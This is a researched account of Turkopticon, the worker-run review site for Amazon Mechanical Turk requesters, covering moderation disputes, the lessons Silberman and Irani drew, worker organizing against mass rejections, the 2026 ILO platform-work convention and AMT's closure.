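Reviewers were largely anonymous, but they often wrote about identifiable people. In October 2012 a worker gave a requester 1 out of 5 for fairness and warned that this person would block workers and get their accounts suspended. Silberman explains that new academic requesters often blocked workers to stop them from taking the same survey twice. These requesters did not realize that Amazon might then send the worker an automated warning that further blocks could lead to suspension, which was frightening for someone living on AMT income.

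The requester was a graduate student. In May 2013 another worker added a comment that called the student a scammer, gave the student's email address and account numbers with several online services, and urged readers to complain to those companies. The student replied on the site that the accusations were false, asked for the comment to be removed and promised to work on raising the pay. The student then emailed the operators over the course of a month and reported receiving threatening messages, sometimes dozens in a day. The student was also asking the university for a new email address. Silberman finally censored the comment and posted the correspondence to justify doing so. He described the censorship as an exercise of administrative power that was unprecedented at the time.

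In the other case, a worker posted a comment accusing a company of using work it had not paid for. The comment included the public registration record for the company's website, which gave the founder's name and home address. The company employee who dealt with workers asked the operators to remove this information. The operators consulted the moderators and refused, replying that the disclosure was regrettable but that the underlying issue seemed to be how the company treated workers. The employee answered that the worker had a personal vendetta. Silberman writes that he sympathized with both of them, but after a few long emails he despaired of doing anything useful and stopped replying.

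The operators had no explicit policy against posting "publicly available" personal information, which they took to mean information anyone could find with a search engine. That test cannot explain both decisions, because the worker had apparently found the student's details online too. Evidence of harm is a better explanation, since the student described a stream of threats, while Silberman mentions none against the founder. The comment about the student also called on readers to act and targeted an individual rather than a company.

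Harm is a good reason to remove a comment, but a rule that requires harm first protects people only after the threats have started. Even then, the student had to keep writing to the operators for a month. Their answer to the company's employee is harder to defend. A requester's conduct can justify harsh criticism, but a founder's home address does not help a worker decide whether to accept a task. The operators sometimes edited comments by hand, so they could have hidden the address and left the accusation about unpaid work. Silberman does not date this case, and the operators may have decided it before they learned from the student what such a comment could lead to.

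### Threats and formal complaints

Most of the operators' dealings with requesters were pleasant, according to Silberman, and some of the requesters' complaints were reasonable. He and Irani thought requesters might get a bad reputation too easily, because even a small technical fault could bring a string of bad reviews if they did not fix it quickly.

Silberman and Irani also received reports that workers had threatened to post bad reviews unless a requester paid for work that both sides knew was poor, and that some of these threats had succeeded. They give no count, so the practice could have been rare. It would have worked best against new requesters, since a single review with the lowest scores would be their entire average. Moderators could hide false reviews they recognized, but a requester who gave in and paid would have had no review to report. In the IG Metall interview, the operator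 conceded that workers sometimes abused the system and that the operators "could do a better job" of stopping it, as could a system built into AMT.

Other disputes were about what a reviewer could publish and how much evidence an accusation needed. In one, the operators received a copyright takedown notice in French and could not tell whether it came from a requester or a lawyer. A worker had pasted part of a task into a review, and the sender objected that the text included client names protected by French intellectual property law. Silberman suspected the task was meant to push embarrassing news about an executive down the search results, though he admits this was a guess. The operators consulted a law professor they knew and then did nothing. Silberman mentions no further action by the sender.

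An academic requester went to the institutional review board at the University of California, San Diego, after finding Turkopticon reviews in a Google search for their own name. Turkopticon showed reviews only to people who had logged in, which kept them out of Google. But a worker had made a backup copy of the site to use when Turkopticon's server was slow. The copy did not require a login, and Google had indexed it. The requester had a real grievance, since any colleague or future employer could now find a warning intended for workers choosing tasks.

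Silberman and Irani wrote in 2016 that the university's board for protecting research participants had received "a few formal complaints" about them over the years. The board was connected to Turkopticon because the server was on university premises, but such boards are poorly suited to deciding whether a review of an employer is fair. A requester who disagreed with the operators had no one else within Turkopticon to appeal to, just as a worker whose task was rejected had no one to appeal to at Amazon.

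## The eight lessons and what happened afterwards

Silberman and Irani closed their 2016 article with eight lessons. Four were about reputation systems, and four were about how workers could gain power in what people then called the on-demand economy.

Silberman and Irani began with the unsurprising lesson that reputation matters. People use reputation information when they have it, so whoever decides how to collect and display it influences who benefits from the market. The July 2014 experiment supports this, since workers favored requesters with good reviews.

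The second lesson was that reputation is complex. Workers in different circumstances look for different things, and a few five-point scales can mislead them. Some workers wanted to delete old reviews when a requester's account changed hands, or when a new requester had quickly corrected a damaging mistake. Deleting them would be fairer to the requester, but someone would have to decide which mistakes justified deletion.

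Third, a successful reputation system has to keep evolving, because fixing one problem often creates another. The operators had learned this when their fix for abuse in the comments left requesters needing permission to reply. Silberman and Irani thought it misleading to expect a technical system to solve a social problem, an idea they called "beloved of engineers".

The last two lessons went well beyond Turkopticon. The seventh was that on-demand work raised cultural questions that regulation and software might not be able to address. Silberman and Irani quote Andrew Callaway, a filmmaker, who wrote that the delivery company Postmates forbade its couriers to shake customers' hands. He thought customers liked apps that kept workers anonymous because the anonymity let customers have servants without feeling guilty. This is only Callaway's impression, and Silberman and Irani present it as a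 subject for study. The eighth lesson called for researchers, programmers, regulators and labor organizers to work together, but didn't specify what each group should do.

### Independent and integrated systems

The fourth lesson concerned whether reviews of employers should be run by an outside group, as they were with Turkopticon, or by the platform itself. Silberman and Irani never had this choice, though a regulator might, and they concluded that neither option was always better.

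A platform that runs its own reviews has a conflict of interest, because it attracts clients by making hiring convenient and may see little profit in helping workers police those clients. But it already employs programmers and community managers, and it has the income to pay them. An independent group has to rely on volunteers, find grants or ask workers for money.

The platform also has better data. Amazon knew what share of work every requester had rejected. When AMT staff asked for design suggestions, at least one worker asked them to show workers these rates, but by 2016 Amazon had not done so. Turkopticon could ask reviewers how fair a requester had been, or ask them to type in the facts. The Crowd-Workers extension copied the data from workers' accounts, a method Silberman and Irani considered complex and perhaps brittle.

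The lack of data mattered most for requesters with few reviews. Suppose a requester rejects 5% of tasks, and seven workers (about the average number of reviewers) each do one task and review it. There is a 70% chance (0.95^7) that none of them has a task rejected, in which case the requester would appear never to reject work. Amazon could have calculated the true rate from every task the requester had posted. But this rate would not have shown whether the rejected work was bad, so workers would still have needed each other's comments.

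Amazon could have given an outside group its data and some money, but it would probably still have had an interest in keeping requesters happy.

### Four alternatives

The fifth lesson was that labor platforms could be organized differently. Silberman and Irani suggested, among other things, that the law or public pressure could make platforms pay for a reputation system run by a formally independent organization. The system would appear within the platform's software and could draw on its data. They compared this to the "former separation" between newspapers' editorial and advertising departments. Such a separation can break down, as they acknowledged by calling it "former". Unless the law fixes how much a platform must pay, the platform can threaten to pay less.

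Alternatively, a government or certification body could require platforms to run reputation systems that meet set standards and are open to independent audit. This would keep the data and the staff in one place. But the auditors would need a way to tell whether a rejection was unfair, which AMT's vague "reasonable satisfaction" standard did not provide.

A third possibility was a cooperatively owned platform. A cooperative has to cover its costs but doesn't have to maximize profit, so it would have less reason to favor clients over workers. It would still have to persuade requesters to leave AMT, where they could reject work freely.

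Finally, government agencies, labor organizations or foundations could support the forums and tools that already existed. Silberman and Irani thought this could happen soonest. It would also change the least, because the platform would keep its data and its power to set the rules.

They described these alternatives as worth exploring but did not test any of them. Three years later, a foundation grant funded a small trial of the last one at Turkopticon.

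### Handing Turkopticon to workers

The sixth lesson was that platforms, including Turkopticon, concentrate power in the hands of a few operators. Silberman and Irani wrote that most platforms worked to some extent like "autocratic governments" run by a small group of technocrats. Turkopticon did not share Amazon's financial interest in pleasing requesters, but the two people who controlled its server still had the last word on which questions the review form included and which comments stayed up, whether they wanted that power or not. Better software alone would not be enough to share that power, because a platform designed to be democratic can still be controlled by whoever has the time and passwords to run it.

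By February 2019 the operators were trying to raise money for an organizer who would ask users whether to shut Turkopticon down or hand it over. That July, Turkopticon (2019) announced that the Open Society Foundation would fund some programming and an organizer for about a year. The operators explained that whenever they followed one group's suggestions, a previously quiet group would tell them the change was terrible. They offered workers $15 an hour to help choose the organizer, more than five times what the economists' assistant had earned from well-rated requesters.

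Irani recounts that she and her colleagues invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops, and forty workers took part. Together they dropped the plan to hire an organizer and decided to train Turkers and their allies as organizers instead, since Turkers knew their own workforce best. Several workers then formed a core committee with these allies. The committee came to include workers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Venezuela, and only Turkers could vote on key decisions.

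Forty people are a small fraction of a site with tens of thousands of accounts, and the committee's first members had volunteered rather than been elected. They tried to make up for this by surveying other workers, talking to forum moderators and holding video calls that Turkers could join between tasks. A small group was still in charge, but its decisions now affected its own members.

Control of the software was harder to hand over. Irani first recruited two Turkers who wanted to learn web programming, with a computer science student to tutor them. They soon found that Turkopticon depended on layers of server, network and browser code that would take years to learn. She then hired two undergraduates to try rebuilding it with off-the-shelf tools that workers could adjust themselves. WordPress and similar publishing software was better suited to shops and paid content than to a review database.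 Airtable, an online database service, was flexible enough but too expensive.

The solution was to recruit software engineers who sympathized with the workers, including programmers from the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group in the technology industry. The committee also moved Turkopticon from the university's servers to ones it controlled. Turkers still depended on the goodwill of people with rarer skills, as they had when Silberman was the lead programmer, but now the workers decided what the software should do and the engineers maintained it.

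Irani's reason for the change was that reviews had not been enough. In 2025, she wrote that a decade of mutual aid through Turkopticon had not led to organized struggle against the system behind the harms that workers reported. Volunteers had looked after the workers while Amazon had done nothing about the causes. Turkopticon did help workers find better requesters, but a worker who avoids a bad requester leaves the task for somebody else, and Amazon's rules stay the same.

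### The campaign against mass rejections

The new committee surveyed workers in 2020 about what they wanted to change. It avoided questions such as what a fair minimum wage would be, which could start the kind of fight workers called "mega-drama". The overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that mass rejections were unfair. According to Turkopticon's website, this had also been the top issue ten years earlier.

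Sherry Stanley, the first AMT worker to become Turkopticon's lead organizer, once did about 80 simple tasks for a requester, stopped to see whether it would approve them, and later found more than 80 rejections on her dashboard. Neither the requester nor Amazon answered her emails. Other workers had already described the same experience with that requester in Turkopticon reviews, but she didn't look at them until afterwards.

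In 2021 the committee published a petition with two demands. The first was that Amazon limit how many rejections could affect a worker's approval rating when a requester rejected all the work, for example to ten a day. The second was that Amazon consult a coalition of worker forums about further solutions. The first demand was modest, since the requester could still refuse to pay for every task, but it would have protected newer workers' access to other jobs. With a limit of ten a day, a worker with 900 approved tasks who received 100 rejections in one day would have dropped to 98.9% (900 out of 910) instead of 90%, staying above the common 95% threshold.

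The organizers argued that this would also help honest requesters, because workers would be less afraid to take tasks from someone new. They collected a few thousand signatures and met with Amazon. They brought a worker to one of the meetings. Her rating had fallen so far after a mass rejection that she could no longer work on the platform. Krista Pawloski, another organizer, said Amazon admitted the rejections were unfair but claimed it could not remove them from workers' records.

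In 2022 a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its penny tasks. According to the organizers, several Amazon representatives told them that the task had a coding error and that the rejections were unfair. One representative asked whether the organizers knew the new name AI Insights was operating under. Amazon took six months to admit the error, then refused to compensate the workers or repair their ratings. The sources that describe these meetings include no public account from Amazon, so this version relies on what the organizers said.

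At a penny each, the 70,000 tasks were worth $700. Amazon could easily have paid that, so the cost of compensation alone can't explain the refusal. Amazon may have feared setting a precedent, or it may not have cared enough about an aging service to change the software.

The case complicates the fourth lesson. Amazon had the data and staff that Turkopticon lacked, and by the organizers' account it knew that the rejections were wrong. Better information would not have helped these workers unless someone could make Amazon act on it. Worker leadership did not provide that power, and after three years of letters and meetings, Amazon had met neither demand.

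The organization had more success with individual cases. Turkopticon's *Breaking News* describes a system for getting mistakenly suspended workers reinstated, along with a weekly report to AMT staff on requesters with low approval ratings. Pawloski says in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that the organization helped fix over 1,000 suspensions. Getting an account back restored a full-time Turker's livelihood. But an outside group was again doing work that Amazon could have done itself, which was the arrangement Irani had wanted to end.

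### Data workers beyond AMT

By 2024 much of the data labeling for AI had moved to other companies, and many Turkers worked on several platforms. That May, lead organizer Krystal Kauffman announced that Turkopticon would try to improve conditions for all data workers while continuing its campaign against mass rejections on AMT. Its organizers joined an inquiry supported by the Distributed AI Research Institute, in which data workers and content moderators research their own working conditions. Contributors included Kenyan workers, Syrian refugees in Lebanon and a Venezuelan Turker who studied the effects of paying workers in gift cards.

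A campaign across so many countries could not rely on one company's terms or one country's labor law. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted the first treaty on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, and says the United States voted against the treaty.

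The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to both online and in-person work, and to workers whatever their employment status. It therefore covers contractors like the Turkers, although a country may exclude limited categories of workers or platforms after consulting the groups affected. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) notes that the convention does not require countries to treat platform workers as employees.

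Countries that ratify the convention must make platforms tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that evaluate their work and how these systems affect their access to jobs. The convention does not mention ratings by name, but an approval rating that hides tasks from workers seems to count as such a system. Workers must also have the right to see their personal data and ask for corrections, which might help someone whose rating includes mistaken rejections.

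This right covers only data about the worker. It would not have forced Amazon to publish requesters' rejection rates, and under another article, governments are to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. An employer reputation system would still have had to collect its own reviews.

It is also uncertain how far the treaty protects workers from unfair rejection. Platforms must provide a review "as appropriate", with human involvement, when an automated system's decision leaves a worker without an "amount due". On AMT the software that rejected work often belonged to the requester, and a platform could argue that the rule covers only the platform's own systems. It could also argue that no money was due for rejected work, because the contract promised payment only for satisfactory results. National laws would have to settle both points. Human Rights Watch reports that negotiators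 ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation with more detailed guidance.

The convention also does not require platforms to give workers a way to communicate with each other. It does commit governments to respect freedom of association and collective bargaining for platform workers, including contractors. That would matter in the United States, where Irani warns that courts have treated collective action by independent contractors as illegal price fixing. But the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it will take effect a year after the second ratification, in June 2027 at the earliest.

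Amazon closed AMT to new customers on July 30, 2026, and told existing users on the AMT website that the change would not affect them. Less than four weeks later, it announced that the whole service would close on September 30. Some people were still working on AMT full time. Amazon gave no reason for the closure beyond an unspecified "assessment". In TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*, Pawloski says that Amazon had seemed to be spending less on the platform for several years as newer competitors entered the market.

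Most of the workers described in Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) learned of the closure from each other. Amazon put a banner on the site on August 25, which only a fraction of users saw, and sent an email two days later. The workers had about a month to find other work.

The closure also exposed a weakness of independent reputation systems that Silberman and Irani had not listed among the trade-offs. Turkopticon had collected more than half a million reviews, and nearly all their practical value depended on a marketplace that Amazon could shut at will. The organizers were less tied to AMT and were already helping workers on other platforms when it closed.
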